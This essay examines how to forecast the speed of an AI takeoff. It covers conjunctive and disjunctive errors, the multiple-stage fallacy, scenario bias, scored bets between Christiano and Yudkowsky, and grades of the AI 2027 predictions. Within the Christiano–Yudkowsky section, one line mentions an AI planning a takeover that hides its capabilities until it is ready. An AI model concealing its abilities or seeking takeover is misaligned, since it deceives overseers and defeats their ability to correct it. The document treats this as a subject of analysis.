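Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* divides a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge into three successive claims: people will build computers at least as intelligent as humans, these computers will rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, and the result will transform the world beyond recognition. A foom requires only the first two claims to be true. A concentrated takeoff also requires that no rival catches up.

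Most of the routes are ways that the step of rapid improvement could happen. An AI could rewrite its own software or spread to far more hardware, as in Yudkowsky's T-shirt arguments, or researchers could find the brain-like learning algorithm that Byrnes expects. But slow experiments or a shortage of data could hold up all three. Suppose there is a 60% chance that no such bottleneck exists, and that without one, each route independently has a 40% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, if there is no bottleneck, and 47% overall. A forecaster who overlooks the shared assumption would treat the routes as independent, with a 24% chance each, and get 56%. Adding more routes that share the assumption cannot raise the correct figure above 60%.

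A 2011 LessWrong post, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's institute, which argued that many separate lines of reasoning supported its worries about AI. A prediction can't be more probable than its basic requirements, even if it could come true in several ways. In the post's example, Mary will go shopping if she is hungry, if she is thirsty or if she needs a coffee machine. Whatever her reason, she also needs money, the supermarket has to be open, and Mary has to be human, which the reader hasn't been told.

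The post also argues that a phrase like "explosive recursive self-improvement" hides many requirements, and that listing them would show how improbable the forecast is. This is less convincing, because describing an event in more words makes it less probable only if the extra words rule something out. "Mary buys milk" is as likely as "Mary gives a shopkeeper money in exchange for milk". One reader called the post's question a false dichotomy, since anyone can write the same forecast as a list of routes that each have requirements, or as a list of requirements that can each be met in several ways. Another pointed out that the post hadn't named the specific requirements in doubt. A third suggested that a sceptic should just give a number, such as a 5% chance that AI smarter than humans would go on to improve itself recursively.

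Long lists of routes to an outcome can mislead too. If there are twenty independent routes with a 1% chance each, the outcome has an 18% chance. If the forecaster gives each route 5% because they are reluctant to go lower, the total rises to 64%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's method, his chance was then 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

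Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to warn against splitting an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities. He thinks people who do so usually make three mistakes:

- They don't properly assume, at each stage, that all the earlier ones have already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought.
- They ignore ways around a stage. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had listed as the sixth never took place.
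- They avoid extreme probabilities, so almost anything looks improbable once they have split it into enough stages.

For an extreme case of the first mistake, suppose the sweets in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance of drawing 100 blue sweets is one in three, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. Someone making the mistake would multiply one in three by itself 100 times. The reluctance to give extreme probabilities can distort an estimate nearly as much. If an event has a 90% chance and someone splits it into 24 equally uncertain steps, each step needs a probability of about 99.6%, given the ones before. Someone who won't go above 95% for any step gets at most 29% for the event.

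Silver's low starting figure may still have been reasonable. Keeping 50% for each of the first four stages and using the market's 74% for the last two together would have given 4.6%. Chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90% for the six stages would have given 12%. Yudkowsky himself allows that a low probability in 2015 might not have been crazy.

Yudkowsky recommends never estimating a probability by multiplying conditional probabilities, which goes too far. The method is correct, and one participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters used it all the time. Criticizing such an estimate is fair only when someone can point to an actual mistake in it. Yudkowsky ridiculed Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Several readers couldn't see that Kaufman had made any of the three mistakes, though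 one found a plausible candidate. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that getting and keeping someone frozen would go well. If it did go well, cryonics had probably become large and successful, which would make revival more likely too.

A sceptic about takeoff can make the same mistakes. Suppose the sceptic gives a 50% chance to each of five stages: AI matches the best researchers by 2030, its improvements come faster and faster, chips don't hold it back, no government stops it, and superintelligence follows within a year. Multiplying these gives about 3%. But if the first three have happened, AI research is easier to speed up than the sceptic thought, so the last stage deserves more than 50%. The AI Futures Model has a similar link between early automation and fast takeoff. The sceptic should also start to trust whoever predicted those three stages, even without fully understanding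 their reasons. But rapid progress would also alarm governments, so the chance that none of them intervenes might fall below 50%.

### The most likely story and a typical one

A detailed scenario contains many things that a takeoff doesn't require. AI could advance quickly without China stealing a model in February 2027 or a committee voting on whether to slow down. If a story has thirty such details and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all of them come true is about one in 800. That is the probability of the exact story, and it doesn't count against a fast takeoff, which could happen in many other ways.

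Even the most probable story may look nothing like what usually happens. If each pixel in a 10,000-pixel image independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white, the single most likely image is all black. But the image will almost always have between 4,750 and 5,050 white pixels, because there are vastly more images of that kind. Even with ten pixels, the chance of all black is only 0.12%, while the chance of exactly five white is 25%.

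A story in which every step goes as expected can be more probable than any other single story and still be atypical. If each of thirty steps has an independent 90% chance of going as expected, an average of three will go differently, and the chance that none does is 4%. Yet a story with three particular surprises is only 1/729 as probable as the story with none. An author who wants to describe a typical future has to include some surprises, even though each one makes the story less probable.

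A story without surprises leaves out breakthroughs as well as setbacks. A member of the *AI 2027* team explained that no specific new algorithm was likely to appear in any given month, but the team expected some advances, so they included the most likely ones.

The most likely ending, like the most likely length, depends on how finely the author divides the possibilities. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of ending up with the goals people want, and a 6% chance of ending up with each of ten other sets of goals. The good outcome is the most likely single outcome, but the chance of a bad one is 60%. The same team member describes first settling whether AI ends up with the goals people want, then choosing a specific set of goals.

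Delays usually make the median later than the story, because a stage can't be much faster than expected but can be far slower. Suppose takeoff has three independent stages, each with a 20% chance of taking one month, 40% for two months, 20% for four months and 20% for a year. A story that gives each stage its most likely length, two months, lasts six months. Its author isn't too optimistic about any single stage, but takeoff has a 76% chance of lasting longer than six months, and its median length is ten months.

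The gap depends on the stages being at least partly independent. If one cause, such as the supply of chips, made all three stages equally long, the median would be six months, the same as in the story. In either case, a forecaster should work out the probabilities for the total length rather than add up the most likely length of each stage. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is shorter than its authors' median, as we would expect from this calculation.

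### Experiments on added detail

Adding a detail to a forecast can make it seem more probable, although it can never raise the actual probability. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though an invasion is only one of the ways relations could break down.

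The experimenters found the same pattern in a question about oil for the forecasters and one about floods for 245 students:

| Event | Average estimate | Event with a cause added | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
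| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 | 3.1% |

The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses. The inconsistency is larger than it looks, because if half of all suspensions would come with an invasion of Poland, the estimate that includes the invasion should be 0.07%, not 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people estimate how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded, then don't lower that estimate enough for the chance that Russia doesn't invade.

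But each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The question about Poland may have reminded its readers of a danger the other group overlooked, in which case 0.14% was the worse estimate. Similarly, someone whose estimate of a fast takeoff rises from 2% to 20% after reading a scenario may have corrected an oversight or been misled by a good story. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which one to change.

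This defence doesn't work for experiments in which the same people compared both versions. In one from October 1980, a group of 93 people ranked possible results for the tennis champion Björn Borg if he reached the 1981 Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. In another, students bet on which sequence of colours would appear in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Even when they could win $25, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so a bet on it can never win when a bet on the shorter one loses, but it has a higher share of green and so looks more typical of the die. Tversky and Kahneman designed such questions to bring out the error, so the percentages don't show how often people make it elsewhere.

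In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky imagines a futurist who describes a descent into nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to obey an arms-control agreement. He asks how the futurist knows it will be China. Evidence for one part of a story doesn't support the other parts just because they appear together. This is compatible with his warning about stages. Every added detail lowers a story's probability, but often by less than multiplying cautious guesses for each detail would suggest.

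Asking for counts instead of percentages can make this error much less common. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher percentage for the second group. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made the error. The rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Counting cases makes it easier to see that the men over 55 who had had a heart attack are included among all the men who had had one.

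### Working through many scenarios

Adding a slow takeoff scenario to a fast one may not keep readers from finding the fast one too believable, because imagining several futures can lead people to give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a remedy for overconfidence, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried them on political experts as part of a two-decade study, described in his 2005 book. According to Econlib (2006), he asked the experts to imagine various futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, including ways Canada could break up. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

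Accuracy also suffered, because the experts gave higher probabilities to things that didn't happen. The effect depended on how they thought. Tetlock called those who draw on many ideas foxes, and those who interpret everything through one favourite theory hedgehogs. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but Tetlock could push more of them into giving probabilities that added up to more than 100% (Tschoegl and Armstrong 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Foxes who specialised in the topic made this error most. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that their scores stayed the same while the foxes' got worse.

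Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% doesn't remove the distortion that detail causes. Suppose a forecaster starts with 80% for a slow takeoff, 15% for a fast one and 5% for one that stalls. After writing a vivid scenario of each, the forecaster says 85%, 43% and 30%, which add up to 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 gives 54%, 27% and 19%. The chance of a stall has nearly quadrupled without any new evidence.

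The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the impossible totals, since the exercises covered only two subjects. Canada stayed together, so anyone who had started to take a break-up more seriously was bound to look less accurate. If Tetlock had chosen a country that did fall apart, the exercise might have improved the forecasts. But probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens, and people can learn to avoid them. Training for a later forecasting tournament taught participants to imagine more futures and warned them against giving mutually exclusive outcomes more than 100% in total.

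An author who writes several takeoff scenarios can at least check whether their probabilities add up to more than 100%. An author who writes only one has no such check, and may come to think it more likely than it is without noticing. The simplest safeguard is to write down odds for all the main outcomes before starting the story, and to change them later only for a specific reason, not because a chapter turned out to be gripping. The *AI 2027* team had a specific reason to lower the odds of a long slowdown when they couldn't think of a plausible route to one.

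### Publishing the probability with the story

An author who gives a scenario a probability needs to say what the probability covers. "We give this scenario 20%" can't sensibly mean that every event in the story has a 20% chance of happening together, since the chance of getting a few dozen details all right is tiny. The 20% presumably refers to a broader outcome, such as a takeoff of under a year, but readers may think it also covers the named countries and months.

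Tversky and Kahneman's health survey suggests that forecasts would be clearer if stated as counts. The invented forecaster from the beginning gives a takeoff of under a year a 30% chance and, if that happens, gives a single winner a 60% chance. The introduction to a story could read: "Out of 100 futures, we expect takeoff to last under a year in 30, and one project to win in 18 of those. In the other 70, takeoff lasts longer. This story describes one way the 18 could happen." Readers can then see that the story is a small part of the 18 and how often the authors expect something different.

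The probability needs to be as prominent as the story, or readers may mistake the story for the forecast, as newspapers did with the year in the title of *AI 2027*. Even a prominent probability may not fully counteract a vivid story. The analysts in Istanbul were giving probabilities, and adding a single cause still influenced their answers.

People may also stop listening when a forecaster gives an outcome a low probability. Tschoegl worked for six years as an economic forecaster in Tokyo, and Tschoegl and Armstrong warn that clients ignore a forecaster who presents an outcome as unlikely but worth thinking about. They think people argue better for what they believe than for a position someone has assigned to them. This favours having authors write the future they find most plausible, as Kokotajlo did, over dividing the fast, slow and stalled cases among a team. But an author can be just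 as firm about a 30% chance as about a story, and can say what that chance would justify doing now.

Detail can also help people plan. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6–9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3–12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Similarly, a forecast that takeoff will last between a day and a century is safe but too vague to help anyone plan. A government that reads a scenario in which a company hides its best model for three months can ask whether it would find out. It doesn't have to believe the details to do this, as long as it gets its probability of a fast takeoff from another source.

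## What bets and track records show

A government that wants odds on a fast takeoff has to decide whose odds to trust. No takeoff has happened yet, so it can judge forecasters only by their record on other questions. People in this debate disagree about what a forecaster has to write down for that check to work.

A forecast that rules out an outcome can be proved wrong even if it has no odds attached. In 2008 Yudkowsky ruled out programmers smoothly improving an AI past the smartest humans without setting off an intelligence explosion. If that happens, he was wrong, whether he had been 80% or 99% sure. But most statements about takeoff only describe some outcomes as more likely than others. "Probably fast" is compatible with a takeoff of ten weeks and with one of ten years. The result can't count for or against the forecaster until someone puts a number on "probably", and critics will do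 that afterwards if the forecaster doesn't do it beforehand.

### Scoring odds

The logarithmic score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and every halving of that probability costs one more point, called a bit. Suppose forecaster A gives a foom before an agreed date a 70% chance, and forecaster B gives it 1%:

| Outcome | A's score | B's score | Difference | Evidence for the better forecaster |
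|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foom | −0.51 | −6.64 | 6.13 bits | 70 to 1 for A |
| No foom by the date | −1.74 | −0.01 | 1.72 bits | 3.3 to 1 for B |

An observer who starts with 90% trust in B and 10% in A would have 89% trust in A after a foom, because B gave a foom almost no chance. If the date passed without one, trust in B would rise only from 90% to 97%, because A gave that outcome a 30% chance. If A and B never agree on a date, the absence of a foom can't count against A at all.

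The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If A believes 70% but says 99%, A should expect an average score of −2.0, instead of −0.9 for saying 70%.

If a scenario gives no odds, readers can check its accuracy by comparing its dates and numbers with events, but they can't check its calibration. If a story's takeoff lasts nine months and the real one takes eighteen, the story is wrong by a factor of two. An author who was 90% sure of eight to ten months would have missed badly, but eighteen months is within the *AI 2027* team's 80% range, which ran from three months to more than seventy years. Readers need many such ranges from an author to judge calibration, because they have to see whether about 80% of them contain the true value.

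### The search for a bet in 2021

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed takeoff in a long online chat with Ajeya Cotra. Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky for a prediction about the years before takeoff that the two of them would disagree on. Yudkowsky answered that his view implied little about those years. He compared the request to asking someone to forecast global warming in the time of *Homo erectus*.

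He also didn't expect much warning from economic statistics. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought regulators would keep imperfect AI out of most industries, and he has said in earnest that self-driving cars might still not be on general sale when AI ends the world. An AI planning to take over might also hide how capable it was until it was ready.

Yudkowsky could be right about takeoff without predicting anything about the decade before it, but then nothing that happens in that decade can count in his favor. Christiano predicts that world output will double over four years before it doubles in one, so he will be wrong if takeoff arrives without the four-year doubling first.

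Christiano and Yudkowsky found some differences that people could measure in principle. One was how long a given AI would need to foom with no human help. They agreed that an AI able to do it in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but disagreed on whether the gap would be more than two years. Christiano guessed that the time needed halves each year. Going from two years to two hours takes thirteen halvings, so on his guess a slower AI would have finished long before a two-hour foom became possible. Yudkowsky instead expected a threshold below which an AI couldn't foom however long it ran.

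They also disagreed about hardware. Yudkowsky guessed that doubling it would bring a given level of AI forward by perhaps three months, while Christiano guessed about a year. Yudkowsky expected software to matter more and more as AI approached human level. This was one of the few predictions he offered about the period before takeoff, and he thought the trend might show up early.

Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't settle what past events had shown because they had no odds from beforehand. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, as a sudden jump. Christiano first estimated that this line of programs was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then converted the results to a different rating scale and got about ten years. Yudkowsky worried that people could always find a scale in hindsight on which progress looked smooth.

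Christiano later offered a bet on economic growth. Yudkowsky would win if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that the bet was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky would collect only shortly before the end of the world.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally agreed to bet on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest. Unlike the $10 bet of 2008, this one had a deadline. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano invited him to raise the figure before treating it as exactly 16%.

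A gold medal would therefore earn Yudkowsky one bit, because he had given it twice the probability. No gold medal would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit, since 92% is only slightly more than 84%. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, his expected gain was

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

At that rate, it would take nearly seventy independent bets to reach odds of 10 to 1 in his favour. Christiano called such updates "slow going" and wished they had more bets.

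He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. It would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the steady growth of models does. It would also be evidence that his ranges were too narrow. His probabilities imply that four years without a gold medal should have lowered his 30% to about 28%, a drop of less than two percentage points. He gave a gold medal an 8% chance, so a hard takeoff and a gold medal together had a probability of 0.08 × 50%, or 4%. That leaves 26% for a hard takeoff without a gold medal, and dividing by the 92% probability of no gold medal gives about 28%.

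In July 2025, large language models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. Participants in prediction markets had thought this unlikely. In one public forecast, the median date for the first AI gold medal was 2043 as of July 2021 and 2029 a year later.

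The bet's wording still needed clarifying. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano explained on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest. The market resolved yes, and according to a comment under the original post, Christiano confirmed it.

Yudkowsky had earned his bit, but neither AI solved the hardest problem. Christiano had given an AI a 4% chance of solving it, and he was surer of this estimate than of his estimate for the medal because an AI could win gold through a lucky set of easy problems. Yudkowsky never gave a competing figure for the hardest problem, so Christiano can't gain credit over him there. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that luck played a part. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could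 already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. A contest with more problems of medium difficulty would have measured progress better.

A commenter who had said 30%, which they described as just an intuition, scored almost a full bit better than Yudkowsky, but that doesn't show that the commenter understands takeoff best. Christiano had warned that the question tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He had also warned that it was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer. After the result, one reader admitted losing track of which views of AI had led to the disagreement.

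### Scoring the 2008 debate afterwards

Hanson and Yudkowsky had left no such numbers about the course of AI, but a 2023 LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, tried to score their predictions. To avoid picking favourable quotations, its author used only the 700-page collection of their debate and later writings, and looked for predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared. The author then asked whose followers would have been more surprised by events.

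| Question | Verdict in the post |
|---|---|
| Will Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, lead to intelligent machines? | Yudkowsky was right that it wouldn't |
| Will AI arrive before emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky looks right, but both men were very unsure |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson was right that they can |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Hanson was right that they do |
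| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson was right to doubt it |
| Can a good design do without accumulated human knowledge? | Unclear |
| Will simple designs handle many different tasks? | Unclear, because Yudkowsky may not have predicted it |

The post concludes that Hanson did a little better, with anything from a draw to a clear win for him as a defensible verdict.

The evidence on computing power is the most convincing. Yudkowsky estimated that a human-level mind could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even one from 1996. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in leading AI projects doubled about every six months, and most of the progress depended on that increase.

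The verdict on sharing knowledge is much weaker. The post notes that researchers reuse parts of trained networks and can sometimes merge two models by averaging their internal numbers. Commenters replied that averaging seems to work only for diffusion models, which are used to generate images, and that two language models can't simply exchange what they know. They added that developers mostly retrain AI systems without reusing anything. The post was also partly describing how people share AI methods, whereas Yudkowsky had been writing about trade between AIs. One commenter thought it was already clear only that Yudkowsky had been right about how soon AI would advance and how general it would be, and that Hanson had been right about the importance of computing power, huge investments and large projects that sell to the world.

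The post's author also had to guess how confident each man had been. If Hanson gave easy sharing a 60% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 30%, a verdict for Hanson is one bit of evidence in his favor. If they gave it 95% and 5%, it is more than four bits. We can't tell which case applies from the words "less likely than it might sound".

A remembered forecast is less reliable evidence than a written one. Yudkowsky later said he had argued to Hanson that one general design would handle many tasks, and he mentioned a remark that humans have no special brain area for designing cars. The post's author searched the whole collection for that remark and didn't find it.

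None of the seven questions is about how long takeoff lasts. Shared improvements and heavy spending on chips make it harder for one small project to outgrow the rest of the world, so the results support Hanson more on concentration than on speed. A dozen companies with similar methods and enormous data centres could still go through takeoff in eight months.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is much easier to grade because it has dates and numbers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how far each measure moved with how far it moved in the story, and finds that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of its results:

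| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of fixing software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the closest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the measures. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging all fifteen predictions directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The grade for the length of coding tasks AI can complete depends on which of the team's own curves the graders use for comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the team's model, but at 66% of the pace of the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

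*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written in autumn 2025, was more favorable. It put events about one month behind the scenario six months after the scenario's publication, or at about 83% of the predicted pace.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had raised the grade to 70–90%. It also dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been much slower than predicted, so some of the rise may come from the change of questions. The biggest numerical miss was the prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion, at least on the survey the team had chosen to measure it. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merged its AI companies by mid-2026, which hadn't happened.

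The authors published specific claims, and most of the early ones were roughly right. That is a good reason to take their judgement about AI more seriously, but it doesn't confirm their forecast of a nine-month takeoff. A scenario with the same events up to the end of 2026, followed by a ten-year takeoff, would have scored just as well.

The team also uses the grade to adjust its forecasts. At 65% of the story's pace, the progress the story fits into 2027 would take about eighteen months. This assumes that whatever slowed AI in 2025 will slow a takeoff by the same proportion, but the pace in 2025 and the pace of a takeoff may depend on different things. Takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, and since writing the story, the graders had lowered their estimate of that speedup for early 2025.

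The closeness of the race is more directly relevant. When the leader is zero to two months ahead, even a nine-month takeoff leaves the runner-up time to follow. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a lead of 3–9 months. The concentrated takeoff it describes now looks less likely than it did then, unless the leader pulls away later.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked forecasters for numerical predictions about the coming year. They expected a score of 88% on the same software test by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* also overestimated the test score and slightly underestimated revenue, so these errors weren't limited to people who expect a fast takeoff.

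### Evidence of acceleration

A fast takeoff requires AI progress to speed up, so evidence of acceleration seems to be the most direct test available, and there is a good deal of it. METR tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length used to double every seven months but has doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, so it now grows about 10-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

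Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several things changed in those months, including how developers trained models and how much computing models used to answer a question. Progress on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems, followed one straight line throughout. That measure gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

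This looks more like the effect of a new method than of AI improving itself, though a single change of slope is compatible with both. A new method can raise the rate of progress once, so that the doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half and then stays there. In a self-improvement loop, the doubling time would keep falling.

Estimates of how much AI helps its own developers are more relevant, but they vary widely. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. METR's measurements with outside programmers are much lower. In its trial of early-2025 tools, programmers took longer with AI than without it. A later trial measured a speed-up of 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

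The choice between these figures greatly changes the forecast. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested extrapolating the speed-up minus one, so that zero means no help, until AI makes coding 20 times as fast and can replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's inputs as a twofold speed-up now and a doubling every five months. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With the staff's fourfold estimate and the three-and-a-half-month doubling time that the team derives from the surveys, reaching 19 takes nine months. With a 1.2-fold speed-up and Kokotajlo's doubling time, it takes 33 months. These are estimates of when takeoff might begin, not of how long it would last.

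Faster coding speeds up research as a whole by much less than it speeds up coding. If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and becomes four times as fast, the whole job takes 60% + 10% = 70% as long, a speed-up of about 1.4. The most relevant recent figure for takeoff speed is therefore the 1.7-fold speed-up of all AI progress at Anthropic that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI in November. It was much larger than they had expected from their model, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow progress in the near term. But a gradual takeoff would also reach 1.7 at some point, so the figure doesn't by itself show that takeoff will be fast.

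### Early signs of a fast or a gradual takeoff

An observation separates two views only if they give it different probabilities. The figures below are invented, and each observation would have to come before AI can do all AI research:

| Observation | Chance if takeoff will be gradual | Chance if it will be fast | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes AI research 1.7 times as fast | 80% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 for fast | 2 to 1 for gradual |
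| World output grows by 19% in a year | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 for gradual | 1.8 to 1 for fast |
| AI's gains keep coming faster without more chips or staff | 20% | 60% | 3 to 1 for fast | 2 to 1 for gradual |

Most of the evidence from 2026 belongs in the first row. Both sides expected AI to start helping with research, so seeing it happen hardly favours either side.

Output that grows 19% a year doubles in four years, the doubling time in Christiano's test. Growth that fast would be strong evidence for a gradual takeoff, because Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to prevent it. Slower growth would be weaker evidence for a fast takeoff, since growth could still pick up later.

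The third row comes closest to the cause of a foom. In the 2021 chat, Christiano described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, in which AI's output doubles once a year for several years, then AI takes over the research and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. Outsiders could detect this only if companies reported how much progress they make for a given number of chips and people. They can't distinguish a feedback loop from a bigger budget using only the models' test scores.

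Companies could also report the share of their progress that comes from software, which Yudkowsky expected to rise as AI approached human level. Forecasters can judge concentration by whether the leader's advantage over its closest rival grows as AI takes over more of the research. If that advantage stays at zero to two months, a single winner becomes less likely, even if everyone speeds up.

Someone who predicts the jump Byrnes describes would not expect any of these signs beforehand, because the new kind of AI would seem irrelevant until shortly before it became superintelligent. On that view, the best early evidence would be how a weak version of the new method performs and how long it stays weak.

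The clearest sign would also arrive late. In Christiano's extreme case, the doublings after AI takes over the research last six months, three months, six weeks and so on, for a total of about a year. If a government waited for three doublings before acting, all the remaining ones would be over in about six weeks.
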